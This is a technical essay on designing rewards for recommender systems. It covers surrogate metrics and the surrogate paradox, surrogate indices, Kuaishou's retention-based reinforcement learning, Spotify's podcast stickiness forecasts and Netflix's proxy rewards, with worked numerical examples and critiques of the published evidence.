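A surrogate can get the sign of an effect wrong as well as exaggerate its size. In the surrogate paradox, a change increases a surrogate that has a positive effect on the outcome, but the change makes the outcome worse. The standard example comes from medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death.

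*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example, which the table below applies to an imagined recommender. The surrogate is whether a user explores new topics, and the outcome is whether she comes back. Casual users come back only if they explore, while habitual users come back almost regardless of whether they do.

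| | Casual users (30%) | Habitual users (70%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, old recommender | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.308 |
| Explore, new recommender | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.930 |
| Come back if they don't explore | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.686 |
| Come back if they explore | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| Come back, old recommender | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| Come back, new recommender | 0.774 | 0.990 | 0.925 |

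The new recommender raises exploration by 62 percentage points, and exploration raises the chance of coming back by 30 points on average. Yet the share of people who come back falls by about five points, because the recommender increases exploration among people whose chance of returning hardly depends on it and reduces it among people whose chance depends on it a great deal. This happens even though the recommender affects visits only through exploration, the surrogate. The numbers are extreme, but Pinterest's one-second threshold had a similar pattern of better averages and worse retention in one group.

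*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Users with more of the surrogate must do better, the change must shift the surrogate upwards, and users at the same level of the surrogate must do at least as well under the new system as under the old. The example meets only the first two. Among people who don't explore, 97% come back under the old recommender but only 10% under the new one, because most of the people who still don't explore are casual users. A designer can check the third condition only by observing later visits under the new recommender, which takes a long experiment.

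Yin and colleagues offer a test that doesn't need those visits. It assumes that the change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and that the designer knows the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. That effect must exceed a threshold calculated from outcomes under the old system and the surrogate under both systems. In the example, the effect is 0.301 and the threshold is 0.372, so the test correctly doesn't confirm that the change is safe. The effect is hard to estimate for a recommender because designers can't randomly assign people to be curious.

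Tyler VanderWeele's three questions, reproduced in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, are easier to use. Might the change harm the outcome directly? Might something else explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome? Might the change affect the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome in others? The second question is hard to dismiss for Google's home-page reward, because users' free time might explain both the early behaviours and the later visits. The third would have been a reason to check how Pinterest's penalty affected less active users before the first launch.

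### The surrogate index

Using several early behaviours at once makes the surrogate condition more plausible, because together they can capture more of the routes by which a change affects people. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them in one number, the predicted long-term outcome given all the early behaviours and the user's background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

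The analyst estimates μ on past data that include the long-term outcome, calculates it for everyone in a short experiment, and takes the difference between the two groups' averages. With a linear model, this is the same as multiplying the effect on each early behaviour by that behaviour's regression coefficient and adding up the results.

Three assumptions have to hold. Assignment in the experiment must be random or as good as random, the surrogate condition must hold, and the relation between early behaviour and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and use advertising to show how it can fail. If past advertisements were informative, clicks on them predicted purchases, but a new clickbait advertisement gets clicks without the purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce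 the error, since people who fell for clickbait leave quickly.

They tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. At one site, the programme had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index built from three other sites, using only the first six quarters after enrolment, estimated this effect at 6.1 points. The effect measured over those six quarters alone was 11.7 points, which overstates the nine-year effect because the early benefit faded. One quarter of data was not enough, as it gave an estimate of only 1.1 points.

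Unlike a training programme, a recommender keeps running. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the usual surrogate method estimates what happens after a short treatment ends, while a new ranking rule affects people for as long as it is in use. The paper's method instead predicts outcomes one period at a time, with the treatment still running. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, it reduced bias by 59.8% on average compared with two standard forecasting baselines.

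### Checking surrogates against past experiments

A platform with records of old A/B tests can check whether the surrogate would have led to the right decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, using 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's 63-day average of a metric from the first 14 days of that metric. The index and the full 63-day data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and relying on the index would never have meant launching a change that the full data showed to be significantly harmful.

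The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were significant improvements in the two-month data, and the index identified 65% of all such improvements. The test also used an early measurement of the outcome itself, and those first 14 days were part of the 63. The result supports using early visits to predict later visits, but it doesn't show that topic diversity or saves would predict them as well.

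Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants considered reversals between short-term and long-term effects rare. Changes to content quality or relevance were one of the exceptions, and a new reward in a recommender often makes such a change. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. A test of three or four weeks, the length of Pinterest's home-feed tests, would have shown only the loss. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. Workshop participants also estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users.

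Past experiments can also help to choose a surrogate by showing which early metric moved together with the long-term one. Workshop participants preferred this to learning from ordinary user records, although few platforms have run enough long experiments. The correlation can be misleading because each experiment measures both metrics on the same people. If chance puts keener users in one group, both metrics look better there, so the metrics would be correlated across experiments even if none of the experiments had any effect.

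Several companies have developed methods to subtract this shared error. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that subtracting it can make the choice between candidates worse. Suppose candidate A's true covariance with the long-term metric is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The uncorrected figures are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error leaves the correct values, but the gap shrinks to 0.2 while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The analyst would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

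Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics at the retailer Zalando. In simulations based on that archive, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time, while the most aggressive correction did so only 64% of the time. The result depends on a pattern in Zalando's data: metrics that were correlated across customers also tended to move together in experiments. Clickbait breaks that pattern, because keen users both click more and stay longer, but a change that adds clickbait raises clicks and lowers retention. A recommender team should check whether its own data show the same pattern as Zalando's before skipping the correction.

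Past data can also fail to reveal that a surrogate is bad. Chen studied a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers in which the surrogate condition did not hold. The surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in just 11% of trials. Chen recommends PPI++, which uses data from people whose long-term outcomes are already known to correct the average error of the predictions. Its estimates are less precise, but it doesn't rely on the surrogate condition. It requires those people to be a random sample, which the first users to enter an experiment may not be.

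These checks concern changes that engineers made for other reasons, whereas a recommender trained on a surrogate learns to do whatever raises it. One workshop participant described how this can break a relation that past experiments supported. If engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, and the figure then stops predicting day-60 engagement. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), whose test is closer to training a recommender, is more encouraging about the surrogate index. It compares customer-targeting policies by the revenue each produced over 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing one. Sigerson and colleagues note that a policy trained on a surrogate index did about as well as one trained on the true long-term outcome,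 although the comparison had little statistical power.

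## Rewarding the return visit itself: Kuaishou

Instead of using surrogates, a designer can reward the return visit itself and leave the learning algorithm to handle the sparsity. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this at Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, with a method called RLUR, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. Some of the same researchers also worked on PrefRec, where they had called such a signal too sparse.

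Kuaishou's reasons for choosing retention are largely commercial. Cai and colleagues write that retention directly affects the number of daily users, which they call the core value of the app. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports an average of 410 million daily users and advertising revenue of 198.6 yuan per daily user, which comes to about 81 billion yuan, or 57% of the company's revenue. More daily users don't guarantee more revenue. Daily users reached a record 417 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), but Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026) reports that revenue fell by 11.1% from a year earlier.

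Cai and colleagues also say that retention reflects user satisfaction, which is harder to defend.

### One user over two sessions

Each step in RLUR's decision process is a request by the app for six more videos. As in Tencent's UnifiedRL, the recommender's action is a set of weights for combining predictions of the user's responses into a ranking score. RLUR uses eight weights, each between 0 and 4.

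A session starts when the user opens the app and ends when she leaves. The return time, T, runs from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. The last request gets T as its reward and every other request gets zero. Since a short return time is good, this reward is really a cost, and the system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95 in the live system. The discount applies only between sessions. If it applied at every request, a return visit forty requests away would keep only 13% of its weight.

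Here is an invented user, with times in hours. The last column counts only these two sessions.

| Request | Reward | Cumulative reward from here |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:00 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Monday 21:10 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Monday 21:20 (last) | 10 | 10 + 0.95 × 30 = 38.5 |
| Tuesday 07:20 | 0 | 30 |
| Tuesday 07:30 (last) | 30 | 30 |

She opens the app again on Wednesday at 13:30. The system learns Monday's reward only on Tuesday morning, and all three Monday requests then have the same total, so it can't tell from one session which of the eighteen videos mattered. It has to compare many sessions, using a critic, a network that estimates the value function Q. The choice of action makes this easier, because the critic has to learn how eight weights affect return times rather than how millions of videos do.

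### Three difficulties and their remedies

Cai and colleagues name three problems with return time as a signal. It is uncertain, because events outside the app affect when people come back. It is biased, because active users come back sooner whatever they watch, and return times differ between weekdays and weekends. It also arrives hours or days late.

For the uncertainty, they divide each return time by a prediction. They first find T_β, the return time that 60% of sessions fall below. A classifier then predicts the probability p that this user will return sooner than T_β. Since the chance of a longer wait is 1 − p, her average return time must be at least (1 − p) × T_β, by Markov's inequality. The normalised reward is

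min( T / [(1 − p) × T_β], 3 ).

Suppose T_β is 20 hours. The predicted return time is then 5 hours for a habitual user with p = 0.75 and 16 hours for an occasional user with p = 0.20. If both come back after 10 hours, the habitual user's session scores 2.0, which is poor, and the occasional user's scores 0.63, which is good. A classifier that takes the day of the week as an input can adjust for weekends in the same way.

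The division makes the reward less noisy but also changes what it measures. Returning an hour sooner improves the reward by 0.20 for the habitual user and 0.06 for the occasional one, so the system no longer minimises total return time. The cap of 3 removes more information, because when p = 0.95 the predicted time is one hour, and the reward is the same whether the user returns after four hours or stays away for a week. If the classifier's inputs include how the session went, it will also predict a quick return after a good session, which cancels some of the credit for that session.

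The classifier also can't predict every change in how often users return. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *AURO*, a successor to RLUR, that about 70% of users came back the next day in one week and about 81% in another. A classifier trained on the first week would make sessions in the second look good regardless of what the recommender had shown.

To address bias, RLUR trains separate policies for highly active and less active users, so that the highly active ones don't dominate training.

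To make the reward denser, the team adds two signals at every request. The first is the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The second is a novelty bonus, which encourages the policy to try unfamiliar situations. To compute the bonus, one network is trained to copy the output of a second, fixed network with random parameters. The bonus is the size of the first network's error, which is larger on user histories unlike those it has seen.

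A separate critic estimates the total of these dense signals, so they can't distort the estimate of return time. But the policy still has to combine the two estimates. It minimises

λ_T × (estimated return time) − λ_I × (estimated dense reward),

with both weights set to 1. Six videos watched for 20 seconds each add 120 points at a single request, while the normalised return time adds at most 3 per session. Unless the system rescales the estimates, watching time will decide almost everything. Cai and colleagues justify the dense reward by its positive correlation with quick returns, the kind of evidence that the surrogate paradox makes unreliable. They also cite Grześ's paper on reward shaping, but watching time isn't a potential-based bonus and can change which policy is best.

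The delay makes training unstable, because the policy has changed by the time a return time arrives. A common remedy penalises the policy for departing from the logged actions, but the team found that this either failed to stabilise training or slowed learning. RLUR instead multiplies each example's loss by

max( 1, (π_new / π_old)^1.5 ),

where the ratio compares how likely the logged action is under the new policy and the old one. Cai and colleagues explain this as giving less weight to examples that fit the current policy badly. As printed, the formula does so only in relative terms: an action that has become twice as likely gets a weight of 2.8, and one that has become less likely keeps a weight of 1.

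### Did it bring people back sooner?

The offline test used a simulator, built from Kuaishou's logs, in which users return after one to ten days. The baselines were TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sets of ranking weights and searches near the best ones. The "basic" versions of RLUR learn from return time without the other remedies.

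| Method | Mean return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| Basic RLUR, current session only | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Basic RLUR, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Counting future sessions cut the return time by 0.04 days, and the remaining techniques together cut it by another 0.07. The team didn't test those techniques one at a time.

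In the live test, users served by RLUR eventually opened the app 0.45% more often than users served by CEM. Daily users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on a platform of this size. Retention rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, so a test of a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

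This is good evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because no group had the same learner with an engagement reward. Cai and colleagues left TD3 out of the live test because its training was unstable. Xue and colleagues ran it live for two weeks, on a platform with 25 million active users a day in the test, and compared its seven-day retention with RLUR's. The difference was 0.004%, with a margin of 0.015%, so RLUR's remedies had no detectable advantage for retention, although TD3 reduced time in the app. AURO, which gives the policy a learned summary of current conditions and explores more cautiously, beat RLUR by 0.014%, with a margin of 0.009%.

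### Combining retention with immediate feedback

Adding denser signals to the reward seems to improve retention itself. In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained GFN4Retention with and without immediate feedback in its reward. In their simulator, the version that learned from retention alone had a 45% lower click rate, and its users took 4.7% longer to come back. Immediate feedback helps the system separate relevant from irrelevant videos within a session. Users also took longer to return when immediate feedback had more or less weight than the chosen setting. In live tests at two ranking stages, GFN4Retention raised next-day retention by 0.015% at one and had no significant overall effect at the other.

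Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention*, let the weight of each signal vary between users. Their system, DT4IER, is a decision transformer, a sequence model that learns which recommendations preceded high future rewards and then generates recommendations for a requested level of reward. It doesn't need the Bellman equation or a discount factor. Its reward has two parts, the click-through rate and the frequency of return visits, whose totals over the remaining sessions are R_s and R_l respectively.

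A network turns the user's features into two weights, b_s and b_l, which sum to 1. Training chooses them to maximise

b_s R_s + b_l R_l − 0.5 × (b_s R_s − b_l R_l)².

The last term penalises a difference between the two weighted totals. For users with R_s = 6 and R_l = 2, the best weights are 0.31 for clicks and 0.69 for return visits. Swapping the totals swaps the weights. The formula gives more weight to the smaller total. Which total is smaller depends on the units of measurement and has no clear connection with what the user or the designer values.

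The evidence for DT4IER comes only from recorded data, so nobody observed whether its recommendations would bring users back. On Kuaishou's dataset it scored 0.852 on NDCG, the ranking measure, against 0.754 for DT4Rec, an earlier decision transformer aimed at retention. Its retention score was only 0.7% higher, and removing the user-specific weights lowered it by just 0.08%. The retention score measures how closely the recommendations resemble past lists after which users came back often.

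### A reward for each search query

Recommenders have even less feedback to learn from in search. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *SaFRO* that positive interactions are about a tenth as dense in Kuaishou's search results as in its feed. But a search session is often a single query, which makes it easier to connect an outcome with one ranked list.

SaFRO builds its reward from three signals: whether the user rephrases the query after seeing the results, how long she waits before her next query, and whether she searches again the next day. The formula is

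r = (1 − rephrased) × [ 0.5 × exp(−g/τ) + 0.5 × next-day search ].

"Rephrased" and "next-day search" are each 1 or 0. The gap g is the waiting time divided by the user's 60th-percentile waiting time, and τ controls how quickly the reward falls as g grows. The rewards below are for an invented user whose 60th-percentile waiting time is 20 hours, with τ = 1.

| Time to next query | Next-day search | Rephrased | Reward |
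|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Yes | No | 0.80 |
| 40 hours | No | No | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 minutes | Yes | Yes, but undetected | 1.00 |

The first factor is essential because users often follow a failed search with another query within minutes, and the failed search would otherwise earn almost the full reward. The factor works only if the software detects that the two queries are related.

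A separate model learns to predict this reward from the user, the query and the ranked list. The policy can then try up to 32 sets of ranking weights for the same query and compare their predicted rewards without waiting for users to return. The full reward adds an engagement score and subtracts 2 if an irrelevant result appears near the top.

Zhou and colleagues train the prediction model with more weight on examples followed by clicks and long views the next day, which they treat as more reliable. But a user who leaves for good, the worst outcome, produces no later clicks, so the model probably learns least from those cases. The equal weighting of the gap and the next-day search is also weakly justified. The team chose it because it gave the highest sum of correlations between the reward and those two components, which isn't evidence about satisfaction.

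Offline, SaFRO had a simulated retention rate of 0.817, compared with 0.803 for AURO and 0.801 for RLUR. It also had the highest satisfaction score, but that score comes from the model that supplied its training reward. The live test is better evidence. It ran for two months on 10% of search traffic, against a reinforcement learner that optimised engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Rephrased queries | −0.319% |
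| Click-through rate | +0.136% |
| Long-play ratio | +0.495% |
| Watching time | +0.611% |

The retention advantage also grew over the 60 days. But retention here means searching again the next day, and a user who found everything she needed may have no reason to do that.

### Coming back without being satisfied

Users can return for reasons that the recommendations don't control. Kuaishou says it has used AI to improve its push notifications, which made users open the app more often. If a notification brings someone back an hour after a dull session, RLUR gives that session a good reward. Adding notifications to the classifier's inputs would help, but Kuaishou may send notifications to people who were likely to return anyway.

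Habit is harder to separate out. Comparing users with their own past removes some of its effect, but it can also hide lasting changes. In SaFRO's formula with τ = 1, a gap equal to the user's usual gap always gives a reward of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, whether that is two hours or two days. If recommendations got worse and a user's gaps doubled permanently, the reward would fall at first and then recover as the user's baseline caught up. Kuaishou may not want to exclude habit. Yicai describes the company's work on retention in 2026 as cultivating users' habits of consuming content. A recommender can earn a retention reward by changing what users want as well as by giving them what they already want.

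Short gaps between visits can also signal dissatisfaction. Suppose one user watches happily for an hour every evening, while another opens the app ten times a day, finds nothing to watch and closes it. The second user has much shorter return times, and only the dense engagement signals lower the reward for her sessions. A user who never comes back has no return time. The designer has to assign one after some waiting period, or the worst outcome will be missing from the training data.

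A newer Kuaishou recommender, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), bases its user-feedback reward on playing time instead of return visits. It compares how long a person plays each video with how long they played videos of similar length in the past. The report gives two reasons for using playing time: it is the densest signal available, and it correlates closely with time in the app and a seven-day measure of continued use.

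## Forecasting a delayed outcome from its first days: Spotify and Netflix

A designer can reward a long-run outcome before observing all of it. If the outcome builds up over two months, such as the number of days on which someone listens to a podcast, each day reveals part of it and makes the rest easier to predict. The reward can then be a forecast that the system corrects as more days arrive, unlike a fixed surrogate, which is never corrected this way.

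### Crediting a recommendation with a listening habit

Maystre and colleagues began by narrowing the outcome. They ask how a recommendation affects a user's listening to the recommended podcast, rather than all of her listening. The reward is 1 for each day she plays that podcast.

Their model keeps a record of how often and how recently she has played each show. From this record and a numerical summary of her tastes, it predicts V, the number of later days on which she will play the show. They call this the show's stickiness. Apart from a term that is the same for every show, the value of recommending a show today is

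[ P(plays it if recommended) − P(plays it if not) ] × [ 1 + V(after playing it) − V(after not playing it) ].

This formula equals the value function Q under two main assumptions. The first is that a recommendation has no indirect effects, so if the system doesn't recommend a show, her future listening to that show doesn't depend on what it recommended instead. The second is that a recommendation affects her later listening only through whether she plays the show today. Someone who finds a podcast through a banner should then be as likely to keep listening as a similar person who finds it by searching. Maystre and colleagues concede that the first assumption is probably false, because a new show can displace other listening and a bad suggestion can make someone close the app.

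For shows the user has never tried, the formula becomes simpler. Spotify withheld some promotions it had already chosen, and those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show. Both "if not" terms are therefore close to zero, which leaves

score = chance of playing × (1 + stickiness).

Suppose 10% of users would try a comedy podcast and return to it on 2 later days, while 6% would try a news podcast and return to it on 6 later days. The comedy podcast scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.30 and the news podcast scores 0.06 × (1 + 6) = 0.42, so the system recommends the news podcast even though fewer users would try it.

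For familiar shows, the subtraction matters more. If a regular listener would play a show with probability 0.85 anyway and 0.90 after a recommendation, the recommendation earns only 0.05. This accounts for habit better than Kuaishou's return-time reward, which can credit a session for a visit that would have happened anyway. However, Spotify had tested this part only on past data.

### What the narrower outcome gains and omits

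The first live test ran for a week in twelve markets and gave each user one banner recommendation, from a list of 3 to 74 Spotify exclusives that editors had picked. The control group got the show they were most likely to play. For 63% of users, the methods under test didn't all choose the same show. Among those users, the long-term score raised minutes spent listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and active days by 32%, but fewer people tried the show.

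A nine-week test on a shelf of recommendations, with tens of thousands of eligible shows, measured podcast listening across the whole app. Total podcast minutes in the eighth week rose by 1.7%, and 5.4% more users found a show they kept listening to. The 1.7% rise is much smaller than the 81% but more important, because it means the new habits didn't just replace listening to other podcasts. They may still have replaced listening to music, which the reported metrics don't cover.

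The narrower outcome also needs far less data. Maystre and colleagues tried comparing the two banner policies by each user's total podcast minutes over 60 days, but 2.56 million recommendations were not enough to tell them apart. The standard error was over 350 times that of their method, which multiplies the rate of first plays by a separate estimate of later listening. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the broad measure would need more than 120,000 times as much data to match that precision. But the two methods estimate the same thing only if the assumptions hold.

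The reward also does not measure whether people stay with Spotify. The model gives every user a fixed chance of leaving, whatever the system recommends. The reward is therefore consistent with the goal of forming podcast habits, but with satisfaction or retention only as far as those habits contribute to them.

### Updating the forecast as days arrive

Spotify's first stickiness models learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so a new podcast got a default value for its first two months, however good it was. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a Bayesian filter, a model that starts with an estimate based on past shows and updates it as data arrive.

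The filter treats each show as having an average listening pattern over the 59 days after discovery, and each listener's record as a noisy copy of that pattern. It uses past shows to estimate the typical pattern, how much shows differ, and how strongly a show's early days predict its later ones.

A simplified version with invented numbers has only two periods. On past shows, listeners returned on an average of 1.2 of the first 10 days and 2.4 of the other 49, or 3.6 in total. Across shows, the early average has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.48 with the total, which itself has a variance of 1.80. Individual listeners' early counts vary around their show's average with a variance of 4. If n listeners to a new show return on an average of 1.7 early days, the new estimate of the total is

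3.6 + [ 0.48 / (0.16 + 4/n) ] × (1.7 − 1.2).

| Listeners observed for 10 days | Estimated return days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 5.1 | 0.60 |

With ten listeners, the filter attributes most of the surprise to chance. With a hundred, it raises the forecast by 1.2 days, more than the 0.5 observed so far, because shows that start well usually do well later. The last row shows the uncertainty that remains until the later days are observed. The real filter does the same with 59 separate days and can combine data from listeners who discovered the show on different dates.

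In Spotify's data, the first eight days explained half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month explained 95%, assuming enough listeners to average out the noise.

### Forecasting against waiting

McDonald and colleagues combined the filter with a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options and gets the result only for the option it chose. For each recommendation, the algorithm draws a random value for every show from its current estimate and picks the show with the highest value. If an established show has an estimate of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the untested show in the table would beat it in about 38% of draws, so the system would try the new show often until it had more data on it.

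The test replayed real listening records for 200 podcasts over 180 simulated days. One rival algorithm waited for the full 60-day outcome, so it learned nothing for the first two months. Another used a fixed early proxy, whether the listener came back the next day. It did about as well as the filter for a month but then stopped improving, because it had settled on shows that were good at bringing people back the next day but mediocre over two months. The filter performed nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm that saw all 60 days immediately.

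*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, made the simulation harder by replacing one of 60 shows every day. Waiting for the full results then did no better than using the next-day proxy, because a show left the catalogue at about the time its results came in. Compared with always choosing the best show, the filter lost less than half as much listening as either method. However, it did about as badly as waiting when it began from an uninformative starting point instead of what it had learned from past shows. Most of its advantage therefore comes from the historical link between early and late listening, so the method would offer little to a platform without comparable past items.

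They also report a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups got the score described above, but the control group's stickiness estimates used only complete 60-day records. The table gives the filter's effect per recommendation seen.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
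| Minutes over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gains came from choosing better shows for each listener. Months later, Zhang and colleagues found that the filter had shifted recommendations from the less sticky half of new shows towards the stickiest ones.

This is strong evidence for forecasting over waiting. But the live system ranked shows by their estimated value without random draws, so the test did not evaluate the algorithm's exploration. The test also had no group with a fixed early proxy, and these metrics count only listening that began with a click on a recommendation. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations.

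### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix starts from a goal that is harder to measure, long-term member satisfaction. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider retention as the reward, since satisfied members should stay, but judge it too noisy and insensitive to optimise on its own.

Their alternative is a proxy reward, a function of what the member does with the recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Engineers revise this function by repeatedly forming a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, writing it into the reward, training a new policy and running an A/B test.

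Some feedback takes weeks to arrive or never comes. A member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and finish it a month later. Gu, Tavares and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in live-streaming, where viewers click nearly 90 times as often as they follow a channel. Treating missing feedback as negative too early adds errors to the training data, but waiting too long makes the data stale. At Netflix, a stale policy is especially bad at recommending new titles.

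Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what it has already observed. In a hypothetical example, the reward is 1 for finishing a season plus 1 for a thumbs-up. After one evening, the model might predict a 0.4 chance that a member will finish and a 0.1 chance that she will give a thumbs-up, for a reward of 0.5. If she finishes within the week and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up rises to 0.3, the reward for the same recommendation is 1.3 the next time the policy trains.

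Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward still depends only on observed behaviour. They prefer it because engineers can reason more easily about a simple function of thumbs-ups than about a complicated function of early viewing. This helps consistency because people can inspect and dispute the definition of success separately from the forecast.

If the reward isn't a simple sum of outcomes, combining separate forecasts of each outcome can give the wrong expected reward. Suppose the reward is 1 only when a member both finishes a show and gives it a thumbs-up. The chance of finishing is 0.5, the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.3, and only members who finish ever give one. The expected reward is 0.3, but multiplying the two forecasts gives 0.15. The designer would have to predict the chance that both happen directly.

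### When offline and online results disagree

Better inputs or network designs often improve Netflix's offline scores but leave online metrics flat or make them worse. Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to the proxy reward, so they treat the model's improvement as real and adjust the reward until an A/B test is positive.

This is a reasonable response, but repeated revision makes a false positive more likely. If a team tested five changes that had no effect, it would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one significant gain at the usual 5% threshold. Testing the winning version again in a new experiment would guard against this.

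### GenRec: weighting examples by their forecast value

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker built on a large language model. The ranker takes a text summary of the member's history as input and scores every title in the catalogue. Because true long-term metrics are "noisy and delayed", separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with later outcomes. Engagement gets a higher value if it tends to precede return visits, wider exploration of the catalogue or sustained use.

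The ranker learns to predict which titles members engage with, and the reward models determine how much each example counts. If an example has weight w, its contribution to the ranking loss is

−w × log P(title the member engaged with).

Suppose the data for similar members contain only 900 plays of a popular series, each with weight 1, and 100 plays of a film, each with weight 3. The ranker would learn probabilities of 900/1,200 = 0.75 for the series and 300/1,200 = 0.25 for the film. It would still rank the series first, although each play of the film has three times the value.

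The update has the same form as REINFORCE's, but without the correction for which items earlier recommenders showed. It therefore keeps GenRec close to past behaviour, which limits how much it can gain or exploit errors in the reward models.

Li and colleagues chose weighting over full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper to train and maintain, not because it gives better results. In preliminary experiments, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common in language model training, improved on ordinary supervised training, but the team postponed using it because of its cost.

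Some of the weights also serve business aims, such as the balance between films, games and live events. A high weight may therefore mean that Netflix wants to promote games, even if members would be happier with films. Including these aims in the reward makes it harder to tell how consistent it is with member satisfaction.

In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core online metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain. GenRec differed from the existing ranker in its model, inputs and training data, so the test doesn't show how much the reward weights contributed.

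### When the forecast comes from another recommender

All these forecasts come from data collected under earlier recommenders. At Spotify, a show's stickiness depends partly on later recommendations that remind people of it. If another team stopped showing those reminders, the old forecasts would be too high, even for the same show and the same listener.

Spotify has some evidence that its forecasts stay accurate under moderate changes. It trained the banner's stickiness model on discoveries from anywhere in the app, and the predictions almost perfectly matched what happened after banner recommendations. A new policy that favours a different kind of item, such as clickbait, is a harder case because it can violate the surrogate condition.

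Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose a method, LOPE, that relaxes this condition. They split the expected long-term outcome into two parts:

outcome = g(user, early feedback) + h(user, item, early feedback).

Early feedback can predict the first part. The second part, h, still depends on the item after accounting for that feedback. The surrogate condition amounts to assuming that h is zero.

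Suppose users click on 50% of ordinary items and 80% of clickbait items. Users who click are then active for 4 days on average, and users who don't click for 2, but clickbait lowers both averages by 1 day. The old recommender shows clickbait 20% of the time and the new one 80%. The true average is 2.92 active days under the old recommender and 2.68 under the new one.

| Estimate for the new recommender | Days |
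|---|---|
| Forecast from clicks alone | 3.24 |
| Reweighting old outcomes by item | 2.68 |
| LOPE with the correct item effect (−1) | 2.68 |
| LOPE with half the item effect (−0.5) | 2.96 |

The click-based forecast shows an improvement even though the new recommender is worse. Reweighting by item, the standard off-policy correction, gives the right answer on average but counts every outcome after a clickbait item 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, which amplifies noise.

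LOPE subtracts its estimate of h from each old outcome. It then reweights the remainder by how much more or less often the new recommender produces that early feedback, and adds back the average h for the items the new recommender would show. In the example, clicks rise from 56% to 74% of cases, so the weights are only 1.32 for a click and 0.59 for no click. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, this reduces the variance due to that noise to about a third.

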